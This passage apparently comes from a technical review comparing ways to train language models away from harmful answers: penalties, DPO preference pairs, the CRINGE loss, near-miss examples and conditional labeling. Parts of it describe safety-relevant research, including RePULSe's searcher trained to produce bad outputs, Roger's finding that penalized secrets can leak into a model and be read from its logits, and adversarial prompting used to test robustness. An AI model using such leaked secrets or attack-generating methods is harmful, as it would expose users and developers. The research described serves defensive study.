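A model never rewarded for a correct answer scored within a point of the best method on the first attempt and kept the original model's range. The results were even closer for Qwen3-4B, which reached 94.0 at Pass@1 and 98.0 at Pass@64 when trained only on its wrong answers, compared with 93.9 and 98.2 for GRPO. Training Qwen3-4B only on its correct answers did not improve it.

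Small differences at high k may be noise. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, negative-only training beat the original model by 53.3 to 46.7 at Pass@256, a difference of two problems. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) re-examined the common finding that reinforcement learning helps at low k but hurts at high k. In nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, no such reversal remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gap between PPO and the original model is small enough that it may also be noise, but the fall to 91.2 under positive-only training is much larger.

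Positive-only training also differs somewhat from correction, because it rewards right answers the model has already produced, while a correction can supply one it has not. The study compared penalties with rewards and did not test writing better answers to problems the model had failed.

A more recent paper, *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026), also supports penalizing mistakes. It describes a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the probability of an answer by itself, P(y), rather than its probability given the question. After 20 training steps with negative samples only, the model wrote more than six times as many reflections on its own reasoning as before. It reached 86% accuracy in a third of the steps that standard reinforcement learning needed.

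### What has to be likely already

Negative-only training makes wrong answers less likely, so it helps only if the model can already produce good ones, as the models in the mathematics experiments could. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the MATH problems on its first attempt and 97% within 256 attempts. Qwen3-4B had even more unused ability. The researchers trained it with its "thinking" mode off, and it already scored 94.5 with that mode on. Zhu and colleagues say that negative reinforcement refines existing knowledge rather than teaching new behavior.

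In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) later tested this claim and several other surprising ones about reinforcement learning on a Qwen and a Llama model, using both mathematics and logic puzzles. Negative-only training helped mainly where the model was already good at the task, as measured by Pass@k. It helped little on unfamiliar tasks, where ordinary reinforcement learning still worked. On one set of puzzles, for instance, training with correct rewards raised the Qwen model's score from 1.5% to 42.6%.

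Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the split between positive and negative samples on three models. Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved with negative samples alone, though less than with both kinds. A model that had already learned to reason from another model's answers got worse with either kind alone. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress on negative samples alone and eventually produced garbled characters. They explain that each penalty moved probability away from likely tokens, and over time more of it reached irrelevant ones.

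Zhu and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem, a decline after hundreds of steps of negative-only training. They prevented it by keeping the rewards for correct answers at a tenth of their usual weight. This version matched PPO's 76.6 at Pass@1 and scored 96.7 at Pass@256. Tang and colleagues also got their best results on Qwen2.5-7B-Math by using both positive and negative samples, with the negative ones weighted twice as heavily. So the evidence favors combining a strong penalty with some positive training, at least for mathematics.

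Behavioral boundaries lack two things that helped in mathematics, a reliable checker and a fixed line between good and bad answers. In mathematics, a program that compares final answers catches every wrong one, however the model words it. Suppose the novelist's trainer had a checker that recognized both A and B as harmful. Averaged over the answers the model samples, one step would lower the logits of A and B by 0.10 and 0.06 and raise those of C and D by 0.12 and 0.04, so all the lost probability would go to safe answers. If the checker recognized only A, the logit of B would rise by 0.15, twice as much as that of C. Judgments of harm usually come from people or reward models, which miss some rewordings. Trainers also often subtract a batch's average score from each reward. Zhu and colleagues point out that the same answer can then count as good in a poor batch and bad in a strong one.

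The other missing element is a single standard of success. A numerical answer only has to be correct, but a harmless answer can still fail the user. Even with a perfect harm checker, C (the safe scene) gains more than D (the refusal) in the example only because it was already more likely. If the model had been more likely to refuse than to write the safe scene, the same penalty would have produced mostly refusals. A trainer could also penalize needless refusals, but would need a judge that can recognize them.

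### Searching for rare failures

On-policy penalties also cannot directly reduce a mistake that the model doesn't make during training. An answer with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in the training samples, yet a widely used model may answer billions of requests. Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of such an answer only indirectly, by raising the probability of other answers or by penalizing similar ones. The penalty's effect weakens as a mistake becomes rarer, which protects the model from needless damage but also leaves the rarest failures in place.

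Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, tried to solve this by looking for the failures. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce answers that are bad but that the first model might plausibly give. In symbols, the second model aims for a distribution proportional to

π(y|x) · exp(−β · r(x, y))

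where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the search favors low rewards. The method then minimizes log p for the bad answers it finds, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the first model's own answers maintains average quality. As the first model improves, the target moves with it, so the search keeps turning to whatever bad answers remain most likely.

In a small demonstration, the researchers had DistilGPT2 complete the phrase "This man is a" with two tokens, which let them calculate the exact probability that the completion came from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly and then stalled. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

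The researchers then trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial, and counted an answer as bad if its reward fell below a very low threshold. RePULSe generally offered a better tradeoff between average reward and bad answers than PPO, the simpler REINFORCE algorithm, and a version of RePULSe that drew its bad answers from the first model instead of a trained searcher. It also seemed to resist an automated attack that adds an optimized string to the prompt, though the researchers tried this on only ten prompts. Because the search takes extra computation, they gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe updated the main model half as often.

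The advantage may depend on the setting. The models were small, and a strong penalty for drifting from the original model meant that they had almost finished improving, so the missing updates made little difference. When the researchers weakened that penalty, standard methods with twice as many updates did better. The researchers also used the reward model to define what counted as bad, so these results are weak evidence about requests near a boundary, where its accuracy would matter most. The searcher is also a model trained to misbehave, so a capable one would be dangerous to release or lose.

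### When a penalty destroys the language

Skeptics of penalties often cite a weak result from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the paper that introduced DPO. One baseline, called "unlikelihood", produced such meaningless text that the researchers left it out of their summarization and dialogue experiments. When asked to summarize a forum post about a relationship, the model wrote "girl" and then "when" over and over. The baseline appears only in a simpler test, in which models continued film reviews in a positive tone.

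The name is misleading, because this baseline did not use the loss −log(1 − p). It maximized the log-probability of the preferred answer and minimized that of the rejected one. As the table of pushes shows, the second term acts most strongly on tokens that are already improbable, and it has no lower bound. Rafailov and colleagues blame the failure on unconstrained minimization of likelihood. The failure is therefore good evidence against an unlimited penalty on log p, even when combined with training on a good answer, but it doesn't count against the loss that Welleck and colleagues had used to cure this kind of repetition.

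RePULSe also minimizes log p, but only on answers that the search has just found to be relatively likely, and its larger experiments included the penalty for drifting from the original model. Limiting the push in ways like these seems to matter more than whether the loss contains a penalty for mistakes. But the garbled output from Qwen3-8B-Base suggests that using a push that weakens as p falls is not always enough.

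### When a penalty teaches the secret

Another objection is that the model has to see the bad text to learn to avoid it. Fabien Roger of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, imagined a model that stumbles on a bug in its developers' code and exploits it for a higher reward. The developers cannot fix the bug, so they assign the example the lowest possible reward and train the model on it. The model might then memorize the bug to avoid it, and use that knowledge somewhere else.

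In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) built a small test of this with Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. The secrets were 2,560 passwords, each made of 16 tokens from a set of 26. The experiment had three stages:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO training on pairs taught it to favor random passwords over the secret ones after "regular". The random passwords carried no information, so this worked much like a pure penalty.
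3. The model learned to write 95% of the secret passwords after the word "reverse", while the penalty after "regular" continued.

The remaining 5% of the secrets had appeared only as text to avoid. If the model had learned nothing usable about them, it would have given each of their tokens a probability of 1 in 26, or 3.8%, after "reverse". The average probability peaked 13% higher, at about 4.3%. The effect was consistent over eight runs and statistically significant.

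That is far from reciting a password, and Roger had to arrange the conditions carefully. The effect required the two prefixes and freezing half the network during the second stage. It appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than 25% of the secrets. The third stage also explicitly trained the model to output text it had been trained to avoid. The experiment shows that penalized text can leak, but not that it commonly does.

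Even so, the result is a reason to choose penalties carefully. Penalizing an insult gives no new information to a model that already writes insults fluently. But an example with a leaked password or an unpatched vulnerability contains the harmful information itself, and repeating it thousands of times with a low reward may store it in the model. Roger adds that someone who can see the logits might recover the secret by looking for tokens with abnormally low values. If the model doesn't yet have the information, deleting the example is safer than penalizing it.

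## The case for training on the mistake and its correction together

A model may learn a behavioral boundary best by seeing answers on both sides of it together. The novelist's harmful email and safe scene share details such as the bank, the fraud and the urgent tone. If the model trains only on the scene, it can't tell which features matter, so it might learn to leave out wording a scammer could use, or it might just learn to write about bank fraud in the third person. If it trains only against the email, it gets evidence that something was wrong but not what. Training on both together can narrow the lesson to the points where they differ.

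Like penalties, preference pairs can spare people from writing the ideal answer. Rafailov and colleagues note that comparisons between two answers are often easier to collect than expert examples.

### How DPO turns a choice into an update

Before DPO, learning from human choices usually took two stages, training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single loss can do both jobs. Their derivation has four steps:

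1. Assume that each answer has a hidden reward r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options, people prefer answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.
2. Find the best model for a given reward. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward minus a charge for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. A number β sets the size of the charge. The exact solution is π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one.
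3. Rearrange this formula to give the reward: r(y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
4. Put this reward into the choice formula. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so it is impractical to compute. But both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and subtracting one reward from the other removes it.

What remains depends only on the probabilities that the two models give to the two answers:

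DPO loss = −log σ(r̂(w) − r̂(l)), where r̂(y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

The quantity r̂ is the implicit reward. It measures how much more likely training has made an answer than it was under the reference model. A gradient step on this loss moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)) · [∇log π(w|x) − ∇log π(l|x)]

where ∇ stands for the gradient. The first term in the brackets is the SFT step toward the good answer, and the second is the log p penalty on the bad one. DPO is therefore a correction plus a penalty, multiplied by a weight that depends on how wrong the current ranking is. The weight σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)) starts at 0.5, because the model and its reference are still identical. It falls to 0.05 when the good answer's implicit reward leads by 3, and it rises to 0.95 when the good answer trails by 3.

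Rafailov and colleagues consider this weight important. Without it, the update is the same as in their failed "unlikelihood" baseline. But the weight reflects a ranking relative to the reference model, so a bad answer that started far more likely than the good one can remain more likely even after the good one has the higher implicit reward.

One of their experiments compares training on pairs with imitating only the preferred answers. A model with 6 billion parameters summarized forum posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, while SFT on the preferred summaries barely improved the model. However, the preferred summaries came from a similar model, so the model may have had little to learn from imitating them. Wang and colleagues, who also split DPO into its two parts, suggest that the negative part may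 help explain why DPO generalizes better than SFT.

### One step on a pair

Suppose the novelist's trainer prefers C to A and takes one step with a weight of 1. The change in each logit is the sum of the correction step and the penalty step:

| Answer | Probability before | From correction | From penalty | Total change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful email | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
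| B: same harm, reworded | 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0 | 0.32 |
| C: safe and useful scene | 0.15 | +0.85 | +0.15 | +1.00 | 0.43 |
| D: blunt refusal | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The paired step lowers the combined probability of the harmful answers from 0.80 to 0.51, compared with 0.57 for the correction alone and 0.76 for the penalty alone. But the paired step is also longer, so the comparison is uneven. Its straight-line length across the four logits is 1.41, against 1.03 for the correction and 0.60 for the penalty. If the trainer shortened the paired step to the length of the correction, the harmful total would be 0.60, slightly worse than with the correction alone. The correction alone also lowers the logit of B, whereas the paired step leaves it unchanged because the effects of the correction and the penalty on B cancel.

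In a real model, this cancellation can help. If two answers begin with the same twenty tokens, those tokens contribute equally to both terms and drop out of the update. Training then acts only on the tokens from the first difference onward, whereas SFT would also train the model on the shared opening. The main reason to expect an advantage from pairs is that this focus may help with other prompts, which the example can't test. The example also can't show the risk of likelihood displacement, because C always gains in it. According to *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), displacement often occurs when the two answers are nearly identical.

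### Contrasting one token with another

Researchers have also applied pairing to single tokens. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares three losses as remedies for repetition. The ordinary loss treats repeated tokens like any other wrong token. Unlikelihood training lowers the scores of repeated tokens but raises those of irrelevant ones. The paper's contrastive loss raises the right token's score, lowers those of the repeated tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, as the paired step did with B and D.

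They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles and had it always choose the most probable next token. After ordinary training, repeats made up 50.9% of its four-token sequences. The best version of unlikelihood training reduced this to 14.4%, and the contrastive loss combined with ordinary training reduced it to 0.8%, compared with 1.1% in human text. Perplexity on long passages was about the same for all three, but on 50-token passages the contrastive loss did worse than unlikelihood training, with a perplexity of 64.0 compared with 27.4.

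This method needs to know the right token at each position. In human text that is simply the next word, but a harmful answer comes with no list of better words. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, got around this by letting the model propose the alternatives. For each token of a bad answer, their method takes the model's most likely other tokens and randomly picks one, favoring the more probable. It then applies the loss

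CRINGE loss = log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_alt))

where s_bad and s_alt are the logits of the bad token and the alternative. This is the DPO formula applied to two logits, with no reference model. A step lowers one logit and raises the other by the same amount, and the amount shrinks as the alternative pulls ahead. The model also trains on good examples in the ordinary way. In the full method, the trained model writes new replies, a classifier labels them as good or bad, and training repeats on the larger dataset.

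Adolphs and colleagues tested the method on a dialogue model with 400 million parameters. The model had to reply safely to toxic messages in one task and avoid contradicting earlier lines of a conversation in the other. Classifiers graded the replies.

| Training | Safe replies | Consistent replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
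| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The fairest comparison is between unlikelihood and one round of CRINGE, because both also included ordinary training on good examples. CRINGE scored 7.8 points higher on safety and 3.0 points higher on consistency, and its replies in ordinary conversation matched human ones at least as well as unlikelihood's did. The 99.9% safety score is weaker evidence because the classifier that graded the safety test had also labeled the new training examples, although a separate toxicity detector gave similar results.

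Another result suggests that the contrast may not be essential. Adolphs and colleagues also tried a model that scores each token separately instead of using a softmax, so lowering one token's score does not automatically make the others more likely. This model never contrasts a bad token with an alternative, yet it gave safe replies 94.7% of the time, within a fraction of a percentage point of one round of CRINGE. Perhaps much of unlikelihood's disadvantage comes from the probability it shifts to other tokens.

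CRINGE also relies on the model to supply a better alternative, which Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge assumes a fairly good model. If we treat the novelist's four answers as tokens and A as the bad one, the method would promote B, the reworded harm, 60% of the time, C 30% and D 10%. A safe alternative also isn't necessarily useful. The CRINGE model's reply to one obscene message expressed regret and then added, "Do you have any pets? I have a cat."

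When a trainer has real pairs of mistakes and corrections, the model doesn't need to guess the correction. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted the CRINGE loss to preference pairs. Their method outperformed PPO and DPO on AlpacaFarm, a test of how well models follow instructions. Repeated rounds of training were important to this result, and the researchers showed that DPO can use them too.

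### What a model learns from a difference

If a model learns from the difference between two answers, the better answer might not have to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), using answers from models weaker than the one they were training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially averaged 63.9 on eight standard tests. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its score to 56.1, since the model was imitating worse writing than its own. DPO on the pairs containing those same answers raised it to 64.5, a small gain over the original model but 8.4 points above the SFT result.

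Geng and colleagues isolated the cause in a simpler experiment. They counted the bold headings in answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which averaged 5.9. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model made almost every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, while pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

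The model clearly learned from the difference between the two examples, but it went far beyond the better one. This is a reason for caution when training a behavioral boundary, because a pair, unlike a correction, shows the model which way to change but not how far. A model trained to prefer slightly more careful answers could become much more careful than any of them.

A model trained on pairs of answers can also learn a difference that its developers didn't intend to teach. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes preference pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The larger model writes longer answers, so training on these pairs teaches a model to write longer answers as well as better ones, unless the developers control for length.

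In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such irrelevant differences. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and asked GPT-4-turbo to improve each answer while changing as little as possible. For comparison, GPT-4-turbo also wrote fresh answers to the same prompts. In both cases, the rejected answer was always Llama's.

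They trained the model with SFT on the better answers, with DPO on the pairs, and with a new loss called APO-zero. DPO rewards only a widening gap between the good answer's probability and the bad one's, whereas APO-zero explicitly pushes the good answer's probability up and the bad one's down. The table shows the change in score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for the best of 18 checkpoints in each run.

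| Training | Close revisions: June / August test | Fresh answers: June / August test |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the better answer | +0.65 / +2.70 | +2.45 / +5.05 |
| DPO on the pair | +0.55 / +5.05 | −5.00 / −3.10 |
| APO-zero on the pair | +7.65 / +5.95 | −1.70 / −4.85 |

This study is a rare direct comparison of training on corrections alone and training on pairs for the same mistakes, and which works better depends on how the correction is made. With close revisions, APO-zero beat SFT on both versions of the test, and DPO beat SFT on one. With fresh answers, SFT helped while both paired methods did damage, presumably because the two answers differed in many irrelevant ways and a model can lower a paired loss by learning those differences. The size of APO-zero's advantage with close revisions is uncertain, because its lead over SFT shrank from 7.0 points to 3.25 on the August test, and the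 June results for SFT are identical to those for another of the study's datasets, which may be a copying error.

The experiment also confirms the limitation of DPO's weight. The close revisions' implicit reward increased relative to that of the original answers, but the flawed originals were still more likely than the revisions.

*BOUND* (2026) uses closely matched pairs of preferred and rejected steps to train agents that search for information and must decide when to stop. If the agent makes an error, its step is the rejected one and a stronger model's correction is preferred. If the agent rightly stops and answers, that step is preferred over a plausible but unnecessary further search. Training on both kinds of pair gives the agent examples of stopping too early and too late, whereas penalizing only one of these errors might encourage the other.

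### Near-misses from toy blocks to language models

Teaching through close contrasts is much older than language models. Winston's 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. From one arch, the program built a description of two upright blocks with a third across the top, but the description did not mark which details mattered. A teacher then showed it near-misses. If the uprights touched and the teacher said that this was not an arch, the program added the requirement that there be a gap between them. If the third block lay on the floor, the revised description required the uprights to support it.

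Each near-miss worked because it differed from an arch in one important respect, so the program could identify the feature that disqualified it. A random heap of blocks would have differed in too many ways. A similar program, described in a University of Edinburgh guide, keeps one description that is too narrow and another that is too broad. It takes in more examples and near-misses until the two descriptions match, and then learning is complete. This method depends on a teacher who already understands the concept and chooses the examples carefully. *Generating and Generalizing Models of Visual Objects* (Connell and Brady, 1985) showed that near-misses are not always necessary, using a program that could learn shapes from positive examples alone.

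Winston's near-misses were scenes to classify. The nearest equivalent for a behavioral boundary would be two similar requests that need different responses. In experiments on language models, however, a near-miss is usually a plausible but wrong answer to the same question.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found a benefit from training on wrong answers. They gave Mistral-7B two "heads", each a small set of added parameters. They trained the positive head on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and the negative head on wrong answers, both with the ordinary SFT loss. To answer a new question, the system subtracts the negative head's log-likelihood for each option from the positive head's, then chooses the option with the highest result. An option therefore scores well if it resembles right answers more than wrong ones.

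On ARC, a set of school science questions, the original model scored 60.0%. Training on about 6,600 correct answers raised this to 66.3%, and adding the negative head raised it to 81.2%. Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one. The system did about as well when the original model replaced the positive head, so the extra data doesn't explain the result. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the wrong answers bring out knowledge the model already has.

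They then varied the wrong answers. Wrong options from the same question worked best, ahead of wrong options from other ARC questions. Even unrelated text helped, such as "is playing the piano" as the answer to a question about chemical compounds. A negative head trained on such text brought the score to 70%, still higher than training on correct answers alone. Near-misses therefore account for much, but not all, of the benefit.

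The result is limited to choosing among given options, and the two-headed system cannot easily write text. Its training also does nothing to lower the probability of a wrong answer, so the result does not test DPO or penalties. Finally, the negative head may learn how test writers phrase wrong options, which would help on the test without making the model more accurate elsewhere.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gives good reason to take this possibility seriously. It tested four models by giving them the answer options without the questions. On three tests, including ARC, the models did better in 11 of 12 cases than always choosing the most common answer letter would have. The strongest result was 58.5% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of how a passage continues, where guessing would give about 25%. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a model wrote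 the wrong ones, so differences in style could reveal the answer. Hamdan and Yuret's other test was HellaSwag, where the negative head raised accuracy from 84.7% to 96.3%.

Style probably isn't the whole explanation. Balepur and colleagues found that models could sometimes work out the missing question from the options, which takes more than a crude shortcut. In Hamdan and Yuret's experiment, wrong options from other ARC questions helped less than wrong options from the same question, even though both share the same style. So how a wrong answer relates to its question seems to matter. A cleaner test would be to train the negative head on the wrong options without any questions and measure how much of the improvement remained.

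Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested near-misses on tasks where models write full solutions. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write mathematical solutions that look convincing but end in a wrong answer. Most of its errors were false facts or misapplied theorems in otherwise coherent reasoning. They then ran DPO on three models already trained with reinforcement learning, pairing each model's correct solutions with these plausible failures. The table gives average scores on seven tests.

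| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary wrong solutions | Plausible wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Plausible wrong solutions beat ordinary ones on all three models, but they improved on the starting point by only 0.24 to 0.55 points. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03%, which these averages do not support. Ordinary wrong solutions made every model worse, which is the clearer finding. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) selects data on a similar principle, discarding hopelessly wrong solutions and keeping moderately wrong ones, leaving about 10,000 pairs from some 600,000 solutions.

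Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer contrary evidence in *Decomposing the Delta*. They ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model with pairs of mathematical solutions and found that it hardly mattered which solution was correct. The model's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the pairs favored a wrong solution over a right one. In another experiment, they took the rejected solutions from the same small model and the preferred ones from increasingly capable models. Widening the capability gap made little difference in mathematics but steadily improved performance in science and programming, which were not part of the training.

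These findings may reflect different goals. Pairs with a wide gap in quality can teach a general habit, such as making each step of an argument follow from the last, while a near-miss can show where a specific boundary lies. A trainer who wants the novelist's model to stop short of a usable email needs pairs that differ mainly in that respect, and easy contrasts can interfere with learning that difference. *DynamicPO* (2026) describes this problem in recommendation systems that learn from several rejected items at once. The easy items dominated the updates, so the models kept improving on distinctions they had already learned and learned little from the cases near the boundary.

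## The case for keeping the mistake and labeling it

Corrections, penalties and preference pairs all aim to make a bad answer less likely everywhere. Labeling keeps the bad text in the training data with a mark on it, and aims to make such text less likely only when the mark is absent. None of the useful content is lost, so the model can still learn grammar from a hateful forum post and how to query a database from insecure code. Like a penalty, labeling requires only a judgment that something is bad, but it cannot push the model into gibberish because it always trains the model toward real text.

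Proponents also argue that a model needs experience of bad text to recognize it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found some support for this by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different amounts of toxic text. More toxic text made the model's internal representation of toxicity easier to separate from other concepts. The model also wrote more toxic text by default, but techniques for suppressing toxicity then worked better and reduced its general ability less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough training do best with no filter, though it studied low-quality web text rather than harmful text. These results favor keeping bad text but don't show that labeling it helps.

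In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering worked better on larger models, and the largest learned medicine as slowly as if they had been trained with 7,000 times less computing power. The filtered models could still learn how to behave when asked about medicine, so a model may need less experience of a subject than proponents of labeling assume. When the content itself is dangerous, keeping it in the training data is also a drawback.

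### How conditional training works

The standard form of labeling is conditional training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used it in four steps:

1. Split each document into segments, such as sentences or lines of code, and have an automatic scorer rate each one.
2. Put a "good" token before every segment that reaches a chosen threshold and a "bad" token before the others.
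3. Train on all the text with the ordinary loss.
4. When using the model, start its answer with the "good" token and set the probability of the "bad" token to zero.

The model learns two distributions, π(y|x, good) and π(y|x, bad), and users receive answers only from the first. But the same parameters produce both, so training on examples with one label can also change what the model produces under the other.

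Suppose the novelist's trainer labels the harmful email A as bad and takes one SFT step toward it. A becomes more likely under the "bad" token, as intended. Before training, the two harmful answers had a combined probability of 0.80 under the "good" token. The table shows their combined probability after training, which depends on how much of the step carries over from the "bad" token to the "good" one. In the last column, the trainer also takes a step toward C, the safe scene, under the "good" token.

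| Share of the step toward A that carries over | A labeled bad | A labeled bad, C labeled good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Half | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| All | 0.86 | 0.66 |

Here, labeling A on its own at best leaves the harmful total unchanged, so all the improvement comes from the good answer. With no carryover, the result is the same as for the correction alone. A real model could do better than that only by using the bad examples to work out what the "good" token means.

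### Relabeling after the fact

Hindsight relabeling applies the same idea to answers the model has already produced, using a rewritten instruction as the label. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* tested this on 12 reasoning tasks with a FLAN-T5 model. Relabeling averaged about 68% accuracy, compared with 56% for training only on the model's successes and 35% for PPO. Ordinary SFT on the correct answers, which is a form of correction, averaged 64%. But relabeling's lead over SFT came from two tasks about tracking shuffled objects. On the other ten, SFT averaged 74% and relabeling 71%. The method also included a term that made each answer less likely under the other instructions, so it was not purely labeling.

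Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, put a bad and a good answer to the same prompt into one sequence, with "Bad" before the first and "Good" before the second. The model learns to predict the answers but not the labels, and when it is later used, its prompt ends with "Good". Because the model reads the bad answer before writing the good one, it can learn from the contrast between them. To keep it from simply copying the first answer, the researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random.

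"Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback" compares its method with several others trained on human feedback. Seventy-five raters saw pairs of summaries, one from Chain of Hindsight and one from an alternative, and either chose the better one or called a tie.

| Alternative | Preferred Chain of Hindsight | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5% | 19.9% |
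| SFT on good answers | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| SFT with a label before each answer | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| SFT plus unlikelihood | 61.7% | 21.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 45.3% | 30.8% |

The raters never compared the alternatives with each other, but the margins suggest that simple labels were slightly better than SFT on good answers alone. Adding an unlikelihood penalty seems to have removed the benefit of SFT. Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than SFT in the smallest models and did better only in larger ones.

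### Five objectives on the same data

Korbak's experiment is a rare comparison of labeling, penalties and deletion on the same data. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They set three goals: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as phone numbers, and following the official style guide for the programming language Python. They compared ordinary pretraining with five other objectives, which treat low-scoring text differently:

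| Objective | Treatment of low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Conditional training | Imitate it after a "bad" token |
| Filtering | Drop the document if its average score is too low |
| Unlikelihood | Lower the probability of every token in the segment |
| Reward-weighted regression | Imitate it, but with less weight |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Imitate it with a weight that depends on how its score compares with the expected score |

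Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 samples and scored them with the same tools that had rated the training data. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 92% lower, at 0.0011, after conditional training. As a rough guide to general ability, they also measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both measures in any of the three tasks.

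Filtering came first or second at reducing unwanted text and beat conditional training on code style. But it reduced general ability more than any other method on the personal information and code style tasks. The two weighted methods reduced unwanted text only slightly and made the models less capable.

Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but had little effect on the other two problems. The researchers then had another language model write adversarial prompts over ten rounds, building on the ones that worked best. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal information. This may be because toxic language relies on a fairly small vocabulary, whereas a model can produce endless names and numbers that training never penalized.

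The resistance to toxic prompts came with a loss of other abilities. The model trained with unlikelihood against toxicity had very low accuracy when predicting the last word of a passage, while conditional training slightly beat ordinary pretraining. This may be because the unlikelihood penalty applied to every token in a bad sentence, including ordinary words. Unlikelihood also did worst on a programming test. Conditional training lost some ability on that test too, and filtering did at least as well as conditional training.

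Labels worked better when they were present from the start. On personal information, conditional training throughout pretraining gave an average score of 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for the best method introduced halfway through. But every model's responses to adversarial prompts still got worse with each round, so none of the methods made the models safe against a determined user.

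The experiment did not include corrections or preference pairs, so it shows only that labeling usually beat one kind of penalty and often beat deletion. The models were also tiny, and they continued text rather than answering requests.

### Evidence from larger models

Later work has used labels at much larger scales but has rarely compared the same methods. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2 developers got good results on toxicity by labeling only a fraction of the pretraining data. Maini and colleagues used their warning token in models about 14 times as large as Korbak's.

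The largest test labeled documents for quality rather than harm. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents on qualities such as accuracy and educational value, then put a label from "low" to "high" before each one. They pretrained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, labeling only the mathematics and code. The labels raised its average score across a set of tests from 43.1 to 48.7, and its score on grade-school mathematics from 35.8 to 50.2. Labels also helped when the researchers introduced them to a 12-billion-parameter model that had already trained on as many as 18 trillion tokens.

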